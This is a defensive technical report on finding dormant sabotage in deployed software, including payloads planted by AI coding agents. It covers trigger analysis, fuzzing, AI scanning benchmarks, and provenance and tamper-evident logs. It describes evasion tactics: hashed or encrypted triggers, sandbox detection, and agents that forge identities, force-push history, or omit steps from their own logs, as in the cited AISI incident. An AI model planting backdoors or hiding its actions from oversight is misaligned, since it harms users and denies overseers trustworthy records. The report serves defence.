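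The fourth result is weaker. DurableTask had no suitable earlier release to compare, and two of the three hosts that led to the malicious verdict belonged to the test environment. Under the tool's rules, the remaining host would have produced a "suspicious" verdict.

The tool also flagged none of the 100 harmless packages in the study. That is encouraging, but a tool that wrongly flags 3% of harmless packages would still get this result about 5% of the time. Since sabotage is presumably rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate would make most alerts false.

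Other evidence suggests that ordinary updates often change side effects. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) tests a system that blocks a package's new version from using any built-in features of the JavaScript platform Node.js that the old version didn't use. The system stopped nine of ten past attacks on packages in the npm registry, although in five of those nine cases the block crashed the program. But 14.7% of patch updates, which are supposed to contain only small fixes, needed built-in features that the old version hadn't used, as did about 40% of minor updates and 62% of major ones. If one update in 10,000 were malicious, and the system stopped 90% of those with a false-alarm rate of 14.7%, only about one alert in 1,600 would be real.

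An earlier method had similar trouble. It flagged 539 of 2,288 updates (24%) as suspicious, and nobody checked the results in detail, according to Sejfia and Schäfer's *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022).

Unlike a comparison in a test environment, blocking continues after installation, so it could stop a payload that first tried to open a network connection two years later. A company would lose this protection if it made a new list of allowed actions from the sabotaged version, because the list would include whatever the payload needs.

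Separate limits for each package work better than one set for the whole program. *GoLeash* inserted harmful behaviour into real Go applications, including the cloud-management system Kubernetes. It identified the malicious packages in 98% of cases, compared with 32% for coarser monitoring. It is not meant to catch changes in logic that use no new system features, so it would miss the wrong prices in the example above.

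Some malicious code, including SUNBURST, also checks whether it is running in a test environment. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports that 80.3% of 6,420 malicious packages used no evasion technique. Packages that checked their environment were the hardest to catch, with an average detection rate of 39.5%.

### Rebuilding the program from reviewed source

Reviewers read source code, but users run a program that a build system made from it. An attacker who controls the build system can add code that no reviewer sees. Reproducible builds make this detectable because anyone who builds the same source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file. A second team can therefore rebuild a release on separate machines and compare the two copies. Engineers first have to remove harmless differences, such as build times or folder names, or the copies will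 differ every time.

Comparing the shipped version of Orion with a rebuild from SolarWinds' own source on clean machines would have exposed SUNBURST. The attackers inserted it while the company's build system was compiling Orion, so the rebuild would not have contained it.

A registry can also distribute a package that doesn't match its public source. Jandali and colleagues cite a user's report from December 2024 that the compromised Ultralytics release on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub. Many Python packages contain readable source files, so a tool can compare those files with the repository without rebuilding the package. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) describes one such tool, LastPyMile.

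In another case, an attacker published a malicious imitation of BoltDB, a database library for Go. After a public mirror stored a copy, the attacker changed the version label in the repository to point to clean code. *GoLeash* reports that the mirror kept supplying the backdoored copy for years, while anyone who inspected the repository saw nothing wrong. Comparing the mirror's copy with the repository would have exposed the mismatch.

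A reproducible build cannot reveal sabotage in the reviewed source. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious pull request in the AISI incident, two independent teams would have built identical sabotaged programs. Their builds would also match if both teams used the same corrupted compiler. The result also depends on which files are rebuilt. The release files for xz differed from the repository, so a rebuild from the repository would have revealed the difference, while a rebuild from the release files would have reproduced the backdoor.

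If an AI coding agent's code has already passed review, a matching rebuild is no evidence that the code is safe. Rebuilding is still useful if the agent can also access the build system, because it makes bypassing review by altering the finished program harder.

### Requests that change something

Shadow traffic is simplest when a request only reads data. If a request charges a customer's card and both versions process it, the customer pays twice. For this reason, GitHub uses Scientist only for read operations.

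A comparison that skips write requests would miss much of what a saboteur might target. Even comparing the responses to those requests may not be enough. It would have missed the silent write failures in Sharp7Extend, because the responses looked normal. Engineers would have needed to compare the commands that reached the controller.

One solution is to give the new version its own copy of the data. *AIM* (2026) describes a system called MyShadow that clones a database and replays production traffic onto the clone. Engineers can then compare the records that each version leaves behind. The company cannot clone an outside service such as a bank or an email provider, so engineers have to replace it with a stand-in that records each message and returns a plausible reply. Checkly did this for its message queues. A payload may be able to recognise a stand-in, and it will behave differently if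 it depends on a reply that only the real system would give.

Even read-only requests can do damage if the new version still uses shared services. Nadgowda and colleagues describe a new version at Meta that sent malformed data to a shared prediction service and left some of the service's machines unable to serve requests until they restarted. In another case, replayed requests kept triggering a timing bug that ordinary traffic rarely reached, which repeatedly crashed machines in a shared ranking service.

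Meta now sends much of this traffic to separate copies of the ranking service, which use less than 1% of the service's capacity. Programs there crashed or exited abnormally more than 200,000 times in 90 days without directly affecting the machines that serve users. Writes to shared data still need separate controls, such as blocking the operation or labelling it as experimental.

### Before the trigger

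Sabotaged code gives the same answers as clean code until it is triggered. If a payload waits for a date in 2028, the old and new versions will agree on every request in 2026, no matter how many requests engineers copy to both. Their side effects will match too, except for anything the trigger itself does, such as downloading a settings file. Engineers can try to force the trigger, but copying ordinary traffic does not do that.

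However, they can continue the comparison after the release by having the new version serve users while the old one receives copies of their requests. If the payload in the pricing example activated two years later, comparing 1% of requests would turn up about two wrong prices a day, so the problem would probably be found on the first day. The shop would already be quoting about 200 wrong prices a day by then, but without the comparison it might not notice for months.

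The comparison gets harder as intended changes accumulate. After two years, the old and new versions would return different prices in many cases for legitimate reasons. Engineers could limit the comparison to rules that rarely change, such as how the service calculates tax, or keep replacing the old version with a more recent one. But if the replacement already contains the payload, both versions will start to return the same wrong prices on the trigger date, and the comparison will show no difference.

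## Can deployed code be found while it is still dormant?

Engineers can find some dormant code before it activates by creating the trigger condition in a test, searching the program for suspicious conditions, or rereading the code with better tools. The delay that lets a payload get past a staged rollout also gives the company time for these searches. Socket reported the malicious NuGet packages on 5 November 2025, 21 months before the first trigger date and almost 37 months before the later one. A company that removed the database packages in that time would avoid the crashes they were built to cause.

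### Moving the clock forward

A program normally gets the date from the operating system, so engineers can run a copy of it on a test machine whose clock shows a future date. The NuGet packages show why one future date is not enough:

| Date on the test machine | SQL Server package with the 2027 date | Packages with the 2028 date | Process-killing in Sharp7Extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Dormant | Dormant | Active |
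| January 2028 | Active | Dormant | Active |
| January 2029 | Active | Active | Dormant |

A test with the clock set to 2029 would expose all the database payloads but make Sharp7Extend look safer than it is, because its process-killing stops on 6 June 2028. Engineers therefore need to try a range of dates. To catch a payload that is active on only one day in the next five years, they need 1,826 runs, one for each day. With a ten-minute test suite, that takes about 304 hours on one machine or three hours on a hundred, which a large company can easily afford. A payload active for only one minute would require 1,440 times as many runs.

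Each run also has to repeat the important operations. The database payloads crash the application on about 19% of queries, so a test needs 15 queries for a 95% chance of triggering a crash. A test that makes one query at each date would usually pass.

Delays that count from program start need a different method. In Pandya's listing of Sharp7Extend, the wait before the write failures depends on the system clock. If engineers set the clock to 2029 before starting the program, the wait begins in 2029. They have to move the clock forward two hours while the program is running, then read values back from the controller. When a program measures delays with a separate timer that ignores changes to the date, engineers have to speed up that timer too or let the test run for hours.

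A future date can also break harmless software, because security certificates expire and other computers may refuse connections from a machine whose clock is wrong. Engineers can run an older version with the clock set to the same false date and focus on failures that appear only in the new version.

Changing the system clock works poorly when the date is only one of several trigger conditions. Moving the clock forward by 15 days would have satisfied SUNBURST's waiting period, but the backdoor would still have shut down on SolarWinds' own test networks. A payload can also request the time from an outside server and stay dormant if it gets no response.

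### Searching for suspicious conditions

Engineers may be able to find the trigger date in the code instead of guessing it. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can search for conditions that look like triggers. *TriggerScope*, by Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, describes an early tool of this kind for Android apps. Its central idea is to examine the condition more closely than the action it controls, since the action may be normal for the app. The paper's example is a navigation app for soldiers that requests the shortest route until a certain date and a long one afterwards, using the network in the same way for both.

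The tool works in four main steps:

1. It traces the program with symbols in place of actual values, so that it can follow a quantity such as "today's date" without choosing a date.
2. For each block of code, it works out which conditions must hold for the block to run, and simplifies them.
3. It marks a condition as suspicious if it compares the time, the phone's location or a text message with something very specific.
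4. It checks whether the condition controls a sensitive operation, directly or through a value that another condition uses later.

Fratantonio and colleagues tested the tool on 9,582 Google Play Store apps that they assumed were benign, and on a small set of malicious apps with known triggers. It detected every malicious app and had a false-alarm rate of 0.38%. It also found two previously unknown backdoors among the supposedly benign apps. On the same task, existing malware detectors either missed 79% of the malicious apps or wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless ones.

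A company that scans 10,000 packages with a false-alarm rate of 0.38% would get about 38 false alarms, few enough for people to read. The rate could be higher for business software, which may contain more legitimate date rules than a phone app does. The tool also covers only three kinds of trigger, and a saboteur can choose another.

*Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers a wider range of triggers, including the phone's model and hardware. The tool traces these values through an app to find which "if" statements depend on them. It then compares each condition, and the code it controls, with those in ordinary apps and flags the unusual ones. In one television app, it found code that decoded the word "Emulator" and shut the app down if the phone's model name contained that word, while on a real phone the malicious code would run.

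Difuzer's reported precision of 99.02% is the share of alerts that concerned a suspicious hidden operation, such as a calculator that looks up the user's location under some condition. Only 29.7% of the detected operations were logic bombs, though that is still far better than most of the runtime detectors described earlier. The tool took less than 35 seconds per app on average, and its results led Google to remove eight adware apps from its store. Logic bombs are probably much rarer in a company's own code than in the apps that Samhi and colleagues examined, so the share of detected operations that are logic bombs would probably be lower there.

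Later work has made such tools easier to compare. *TriggerZoo* (2022) provides 406 Android apps into which researchers automatically inserted hidden behaviour. It covers ten kinds of trigger and records where each one is. A follow-up to Difuzer, *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context Aware Anomaly Detection*, says researchers are still looking for significant breakthroughs in locating the malicious parts of an app.

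### Fuzzing for secret inputs

A date trigger has a few thousand plausible values, but a secret input has far more. Fuzzing can search possible inputs automatically. A fuzzer runs a program on millions of generated inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the code, and makes small changes to them to reach more of it.

Fuzzers used to have trouble with secret strings, such as the 30 random letters in the earlier example. But if the program compares the input with the secret directly, a modern fuzzer can break the comparison into single characters. When the fuzzer guesses the first letter correctly, the program runs a little further, so the fuzzer keeps that letter and tries the second. It needs at most 30 × 26 = 780 attempts instead of 26³⁰.

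The fuzzer also has to detect when it has triggered a backdoor. Fuzzers usually look for crashes, and a well-written backdoor doesn't cause one. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) solves this by comparing the system calls a program makes on similar inputs. In a short first phase, the tool collects sample inputs that take different paths through the program. In a longer second phase, it matches each new input with the sample input that took the most similar path, and reports the pair if the program made different kinds of system call. For example, two wrong passwords should both produce an error message, so if one starts a command instead, somebody should investigate.

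Kokkonis and colleagues tested the tool on 17 backdoors. Seven were real ones from routers and server software, and a researcher who had not helped build the tool wrote most of the others. The tool found each backdoor at least once, and it succeeded in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs (87%). In successful runs, it took an hour and a half on average to find the backdoor. People had to check about seven reports per backdoor, at roughly two minutes each. Stringer, an older tool that looks for suspicious text in the program, found only four of the 17 and produced an average of 308 strings to check.

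The fuzzer did not produce the secret input in any of the 24 failed runs, so repeated runs are worthwhile. It missed the real backdoor in the file server ProFTPD in four runs out of ten. If runs are independent, the chance of missing it three times in a row is 0.4³, or about 6%. Better starting inputs also helped. The fuzzer missed a backdoor in a Belkin router in all ten runs, but found it in seven out of ten when it started from requests aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses.

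These results are strong for code that opens a shell or reads a file when it receives a secret input, but the method is less suited to other dormant sabotage. It varies the input but not the clock, so it would miss a date trigger unless engineers also varied the clock. It would also miss a payload that changes a price without making any new kind of system call.

### A trigger that testing cannot hit

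Kokkonis and colleagues left the xz backdoor out of their tests because a fuzzer could not have triggered it in any reasonable time. The backdoor responded only to a message with a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the attacker's private key could produce.

A saboteur can get similar protection from a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. Suppose a login form computes a 128-bit hash of whatever the user types and gives full access if the result matches a value stored in the code. The secret itself isn't in the code, and working it out one character at a time no longer works because even a small change to the input changes the whole hash.

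There are 2¹²⁸ possible hashes, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the secret is long and random, a fuzzer that tried a billion inputs per second would need about 10²² years on average to find a match.

Hashing does not protect a secret that is easy to guess, because engineers can quickly hash every word in a dictionary or every number with up to eight digits. Hashing the current date would not protect a date trigger either, because the program calculates the matching hash itself when a test machine's clock reaches the right day.

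Someone reading the code might notice the comparison without knowing the secret. Login code normally compares a password with a value it looks up for that user, so a fixed value that works for everybody needs an explanation. Engineers can also edit a test copy to treat the condition as true, then watch what the payload does.

A saboteur can make both approaches harder. Fixed hashes are normal in code that checks whether a downloaded file is intact, so the saboteur could hide the comparison there. The saboteur could also encrypt the payload with the secret input as the key, so that forcing the condition produces only gibberish. But then the program has to contain a block of unreadable data, which is suspicious unless it resembles something legitimate, like the test files that hid the xz backdoor.

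### Code that has never run

If testing can't activate a payload, engineers have to find it by reading the code. To decide where to look, they can run a coverage tool on a few production machines and list the new lines that still haven't run after, say, 60 days.

This works because the trigger's condition is checked constantly, while the payload does not run until the condition is met. In the NuGet database packages, the date check ran at every query, but the lines that kill the process would have stayed on the list until 2027 or 2028. The list would also have included the faulty code behind Google's Service Control outage. Shadow traffic would hardly shorten the list, because it only repeats requests that production has already handled.

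As in testing, error handlers make the list of code that has not run long, because full disks, damaged files or payments that fail halfway may not occur for years. Suppose a company adds 50,000 lines in two months and 10% of them have not run by the end. The list has 5,000 lines, which is still a lot to read. A 20-line payload makes up 0.4% of the list, ten times its share of the new code.

Trigger analysis could shorten the list further. Engineers could start with unexecuted code that depends on a fixed date or value and can kill a process, delete data or contact another machine. A program could pick out this code every night, and reviewers could ask the author to explain or test it.

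A more drastic option is to remove code that has not run, or replace it with an alarm that stops the program. This would disable many payloads, but also the error handlers that protect data. It makes more sense for unused optional features than for error handling.

A careful saboteur can also hide the payload from a coverage tool by putting it in lines that already run. For example, a nightly job might delete accounts that nobody has used for two years. The saboteur changes the formula for the cut-off date so that, from 2028, every account counts as unused. Until then, the same lines run every night and delete only old accounts, so the coverage tool would show nothing unusual. Moving the clock forward would expose this payload immediately, so a company gains from using both methods.

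### Scanning old code with newer models

AI models can read far more code than people can, and their ability has improved quickly. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents find planted code. The researchers added backdoors to open-source network programs and compiled them, which removes most of the names and structure that make source code readable. They then gave the agents the compiled programs and standard analysis tools. In most tasks, an agent had to say whether a program had a backdoor and, if so, which function contained it.

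Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists the results of this benchmark, and successive record-holders show the trend:

| Model | Released | Backdoor tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (extra-high setting) | December 2025 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 49% |

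The best score more than doubled in eleven months. The benchmark doesn't include the stronger models released since early 2026, so a company could probably do better today than these figures suggest. A company that scans its own product also has the source code, which is much easier to read. But Grabowski and colleagues made little effort to hide the backdoors, and a skilled human analyst could have spotted them fairly easily.

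The models reported backdoors in clean programs 28% of the time. GPT-5.2 Codex raised no false alarms at the setting that found 46% of the backdoors, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so its actual false-alarm rate could still be several per cent. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001%.

Repeated scans make sense because a newer model may find what an older one missed. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company scans its code every three months during the 21 months before a trigger date. The first scan has a 10% chance of finding the payload, and each new model adds five percentage points, so the seventh has a 40% chance. If the scans are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

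1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.60) ≈ 87%

If every model finds the same easy payloads and misses the same hard ones, the total is only 40%, the rate of the best scan. The actual total is probably between the two figures, and using models from different developers should bring it closer to the higher one.

It would also be safer for companies to let each new model re-examine dismissed alerts, although they would pay to investigate some false alarms again. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function in which a network program ran commands sent by a stranger, but decided it was probably a normal feature without checking where the commands came from. A company that permanently hides dismissed alerts to save time would hide this backdoor from every later model.

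### Accidental flaws and planted code

The largest public record of AI scanning concerns accidental flaws. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found over 85% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark in 2026, up from less than 20% at the start of 2025.

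These results apply only partly to sabotage. Most of the published Glasswing findings are ordinary mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or failing to check a file path. A saboteur can plant such a mistake on purpose, and Kokkonis and colleagues call this a "bugdoor". A bugdoor is easy to pass off as an accident, but a scanner can find it without judging the author's intentions, and the normal repair removes it.

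A logic bomb is different because it may contain no vulnerability. The NuGet database payloads use the date, the random number generator and the command to end a process as intended. A model that looks only for memory errors and missing checks could fail to flag those lines. The company should also ask the model to find actions that the program has no reason to take, and conditions that have no good explanation.

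### From finding to fixing

Finding a problem early is useful only if someone removes it before the trigger date. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities as of 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, some without outside review, and had patched 629 of the flaws.

Anthropic's ledger, published alongside the dashboard, lists fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received. About 12% of reported flaws are therefore fixed according to the dashboard, compared with about 4% according to the ledger. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421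 fixes and the ledger 202 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

Checking the reports takes much of the effort. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes 34 published reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The curl project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and it had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic's new scanning service may add to this work, since projects that join receive reports that no person has checked. In return, they get periodic scans and don't have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers.

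AI can write patches too, but people still have to check them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex vulnerabilities. Few of either model's patches closed every known route of attack without changing anything else. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models may do better.

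A company that finds a logic bomb in its own product should be able to act faster. It doesn't have to wait for a volunteer maintainer, and deleting 20 lines that serve no legitimate purpose is usually easier than repairing a complicated function. If the payload is in an outside package, the company can remove the package or return to a clean version without waiting for the registry to act. The NuGet packages, for example, were still available for download when Pandya published the analysis. Sorting the real payload from the false alarms is likely to take the most time, and after confirming one, the company also has to check what else the same author wrote.

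## What do records tied to the authoring agent add?

A provenance record shows who or what wrote a piece of code and how that code became the running program. It becomes useful once another defence has found a payload, because investigators can then look up everything else from the same source and re-examine it. It can't detect sabotage by itself, because a sabotaged change can have as complete a record as a harmless one.

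Engineers at Davis Lu's company used records tied to an author on a small scale when they traced the server crashes to his user ID and also found his kill switch. After the Tor alert, AISI's staff could re-examine every evaluation run only because they had transcripts.

### From a crash back to the session

Suppose a payment service starts to crash in 2028. With a complete record, engineers could work backwards from the crash to the agent:

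1. The monitoring system's alert gives the time, the machine and the hash of the program file that crashed.
2. The deployment system's records show when that file reached the machine and which release it came from.
3. A signed build statement links the file's hash to the build system that produced it and to the exact version of the source code.
4. Engineers find the harmful lines in the source code. Git, the program that most projects use to store their history, shows which commit (a saved set of changes) last altered each line.
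5. The commit carries a digital signature and a link to the agent's session.
6. The session log gives the model version, the instructions, the text the agent read and the person who started the task.

Two open standards cover the build statement. In-toto defines a format for signed statements about each step in making software. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, sets out what a build statement should contain and how well the build system must protect it. At the higher levels, the build platform signs the statement, which makes forgery much harder for an agent that can edit only the project's build script.

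An intruder who controls the build platform can still make a build statement misleading. In the SUNBURST attack, for example, the statement would have linked the sabotaged program to clean source code. A build statement also traces a program back only to a commit and does not show who wrote the lines in it. The coding tools have to record that.

### What coding tools record

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, now records most of the links between a person's request and a commit. Each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and contains a permanent link to the session logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The agent has also signed its commits since April, so other people can check that it made them and that nobody has altered them since, according to GitHub's *Copilot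 cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before then, the agent could not work in projects that required signed commits.

Some large customers can also copy Copilot's prompts, responses and tool calls to their own systems. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) says this covers the cloud agent and several programs that developers run on their own machines. A company with its own copy can decide how long to keep it.

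Code from agents on a developer's machine is often harder to trace, because the agents may commit it under the developer's name. Many agents add a line to the commit message that names them as co-author, but *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that Claude Code has a setting to turn off its traces in commits. According to Anthropic's settings guide, users can also stop Claude Code from saving transcripts. Administrators can prevent this by setting such options centrally, where individual users can't override them.

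*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematical proof in the Lean language for which AI sessions generated all 2,778 commits. Only 788 (28.4%) had an agent-named account or a co-author line identifying the agent. The other 1,990 looked like human work. The paper explains that local agent sessions committed under human accounts in the project's early days. One research project can't establish a typical rate, but a company could easily lose most of its record of which commits agents wrote in the same way, without anyone trying to hide it.

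A record can link a change to the person responsible for it, separately from the account that committed it. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) argues that the person directing the agent is the author and is responsible for the changes, however much of the code the agent wrote. This makes it clear who must answer questions about a change, but it doesn't identify the cause of sabotage, since that person may have given the agent a sensible instruction.

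### Standards for AI-written code and agent identity

Git can show which commit changed a line, but not whether a human, an AI or both made the change, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the maker of the coding tool, proposes a common format for recording this. A record can link a range of lines to a model version, a conversation and a commit. To trace a line, an engineer uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, then looks up the record for that commit and file.

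The draft requires very little of this. A record is valid even if it only marks lines 1 to 50 of a file as AI-written, without naming the model, conversation or commit. The format also has no standard field for a responsible person or a signature. A small open-source tool, *agentdiff*, signs its own records of the agent, the model, the line ranges and an excerpt from the prompt.

Birkholz and Heldt's *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (2026) combines a record of who produced each file with a record of the session that produced it. Its format has separate entries for messages, tool use, reasoning and other events. The combined record is closer to what a sabotage investigation needs, because it could show both the harmful lines and what the agent had read before writing them.

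Work on agent identity covers what an agent can access as well as what it writes. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is a concept paper on how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. If each agent has its own credentials, a log can show whether the agent or the developer it works for took an action.

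The paper received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST summarizes the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites feedback, so companies that want complete records now have to combine existing tools themselves.

### What one discovery is worth

Suppose one source has planted five payloads, and a company's other defences have an independent 20% chance of catching each. Without records, the company would find one on average (5 × 0.2 = 1). Now suppose any catch prompts engineers to re-examine everything from that source, and they find half of the remaining payloads.

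| Payloads caught at first | Probability | Average total after the re-review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 3 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 4 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5 |

Weighting each total by its probability gives an expected value of about 2.2 finds. This is more than double the expected number without the records, but there is still a 33% chance that nobody catches anything and the re-review never happens.

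The re-review should be more likely than the original inspection to find a payload, because engineers know something is wrong and may know what it looks like. The 50% rate is still an assumption, and would be too high if the five payloads had little in common. A company without records would also re-examine some code, such as the rest of the affected file, so the real gain from the records is probably smaller.

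Gaps in the records reduce the gain quickly. Engineers can connect two payloads only if both have a record. If a share *c* of the code has one, and the gaps are random, the expected number of finds is

1 + 2*c* × [1 − (1 − 0.2*c*)⁴]

| Share of code with a record | Expected finds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 28% | 1.1 |

If only 28% of changes are recorded, roughly the share of marked commits in the Lean project, about nine tenths of the benefit disappears. A saboteur who can choose which changes go unrecorded would reduce the remaining benefit further.

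If the source planted only one payload, as when a model leaves a single backdoor for a later model to use, there is nothing else to find. The session log could still help engineers work out whether the model planted the backdoor unprompted or an outsider misled it.

### What counts as the same source?

The right group of changes to re-examine depends on why the agent planted the payload:

| Cause | What engineers should re-examine |
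|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in a document or skill | Every session that read the same text |
| A badly specified task | Sessions with similar instructions |
| A corrupted or misaligned model | Everything that model wrote |

The last group can be very large. Morph's *Agent Trace* (2026) reports 135,000 commits a day for Claude Code alone, or about four million a month. Even a single company that runs 1,000 sessions a day with the same model would have about 180,000 sessions to check after six months. At 20 minutes each, that is 60,000 hours, or about 33 years of work for one person. By comparison, checking 200 sessions that read the same poisoned skill would take about 67 hours.

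Engineers could therefore start with the session that produced the payload, then check other sessions that shared its instructions or reading material. To find out whether the whole model is suspect, they could re-examine a random sample of its other work. If one session in 1,000 contains a payload and re-review catches half of the payloads in the sessions it covers, reviewing about 6,000 sessions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one payload and would take about 2,000 hours.

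AI scanners could do much of the initial review. A company should use a model from another developer for this, since a corrupted model might overlook its own payloads. If the company suspects a model's entire output, it would probably also have to stop using that model during the investigation. If that model writes most of the company's code, managers will have a strong reason to settle for a narrower explanation.

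### Where the trail breaks

Routine version-control operations can break the link between a line and its session. Many teams squash a change before they merge it, combining its commits into one. The new commit does not keep the original signatures, and it may not keep the links to the sessions. If the change came from five sessions, engineers may no longer be able to tell which one produced a particular line. The Agent Trace draft leaves the handling of merges and rebases (moving commits to a new starting point) to each tool.

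Later edits cause a similar problem. If somebody reformats a file, Git attributes every changed line to the reformatting commit, and engineers have to look further back for the original author. The Agent Trace format can store a hash of each range of lines so that tools can recognise the lines after someone moves them, but changing a single character changes the hash.

People and agents also edit each other's code. The draft has a "mixed" label for this, but the label doesn't show who wrote the harmful part. A developer might accept 30 lines from an agent and change one number, and that number might be the trigger date. When engineers re-examine a source's work, they should therefore include all the mixed code it contributed to, which gives them more code to check.

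An author can also deliberately use a false identity. Git accepts any author name and email address a user enters, so an unsigned author field proves little. The malicious NuGet packages had inconsistent author names although one account uploaded them all, and the agent in the AISI incident used a second account to vouch for its code. A signature is better evidence, but it proves only that somebody had access to the signing key. If an agent can use a developer's key, its commits will look like the developer's.

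When records are missing, the style of a change may help identify the agent. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents. The classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that accounts for both missed and false identifications. The clues included how Codex lays out its commit messages and how much Copilot writes in its descriptions.

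Fingerprinting distinguishes products well, but it doesn't identify the session or show what the agent had read. *AgenTag* (2026), which used the same pull requests plus 6,618 attributed to humans, found that the code changes added almost nothing to identifying the agent. Most of the useful evidence is therefore in text that an agent could easily write differently. The fingerprinting paper leaves resistance to deliberate disguise to future work, so a company shouldn't rely on the method against a saboteur.

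Labels can also give people and agents a reason to hide that AI wrote the code. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a rule that every pull request marked as Codex's work needs two human approvals. This means AI-written code gets more review, but a developer in a hurry can avoid the second approval by removing the label. Requiring the same approvals for unmarked code would remove that incentive.

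### Making changes to the log visible

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete old ones. A hash chain lets outsiders check that nobody has done so. The hash of each entry depends on its content and on the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000 entries, the hash of that entry changes, and so do the 9,500 hashes after it. Anyone who kept one of the later hashes can see that it no longer matches the log.

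Git's history has a similar structure. Each commit's identifier depends on the commits before it, so rewriting an old commit changes the identifiers of all the commits built on it. This makes tampering detectable but doesn't prevent it. The Hacker News reports that the agent in the AISI incident used a force push, which replaces the shared history with the user's version. A project can block force pushes on its main branch, and a separate copy of the history would reveal any that got through.

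An agent with full control of a hash-chained log could alter an entry and recompute every later hash, which would leave a valid chain. It could also delete the latest entries. To expose both, the company has to send the newest hash regularly to a system that the agent can't write to, perhaps one that another organisation runs. If the company does this every hour, an agent can't secretly alter anything logged before the last hash was sent. The hashes reveal missing entries but can't restore them, so the company also needs a second copy of the log.

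A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when someone added it. If an agent keeps its own log, it can leave out the step in which it planted the payload. A separate program should therefore record the messages and tool calls as they pass between the model and the outside world. Summaries are a poor substitute for this record. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* reports that AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured the agent's actual decisions.

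### Logs that expire before the trigger date

Claude Code deletes session files from the developer's machine after 30 days by default. If an agent had planted a payload on 1 August 2024 with a trigger date of 8 August 2027, its local log would have been deleted almost three years before the payload activated. Users can set a longer period, but they have to do so before they know they will need the log.

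The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for organisations that use such systems.

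These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit scoring, some law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

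An ordinary coding agent is probably not a high-risk system, because writing business software is not among the listed uses. Screening job applicants is a listed use, but the Act requires logs of how the screening system operates, which would not necessarily show which agent wrote its code. Even if the six-month minimum applied to coding sessions, a log from August 2024 could have been deleted in February 2025, two and a half years before the trigger date.

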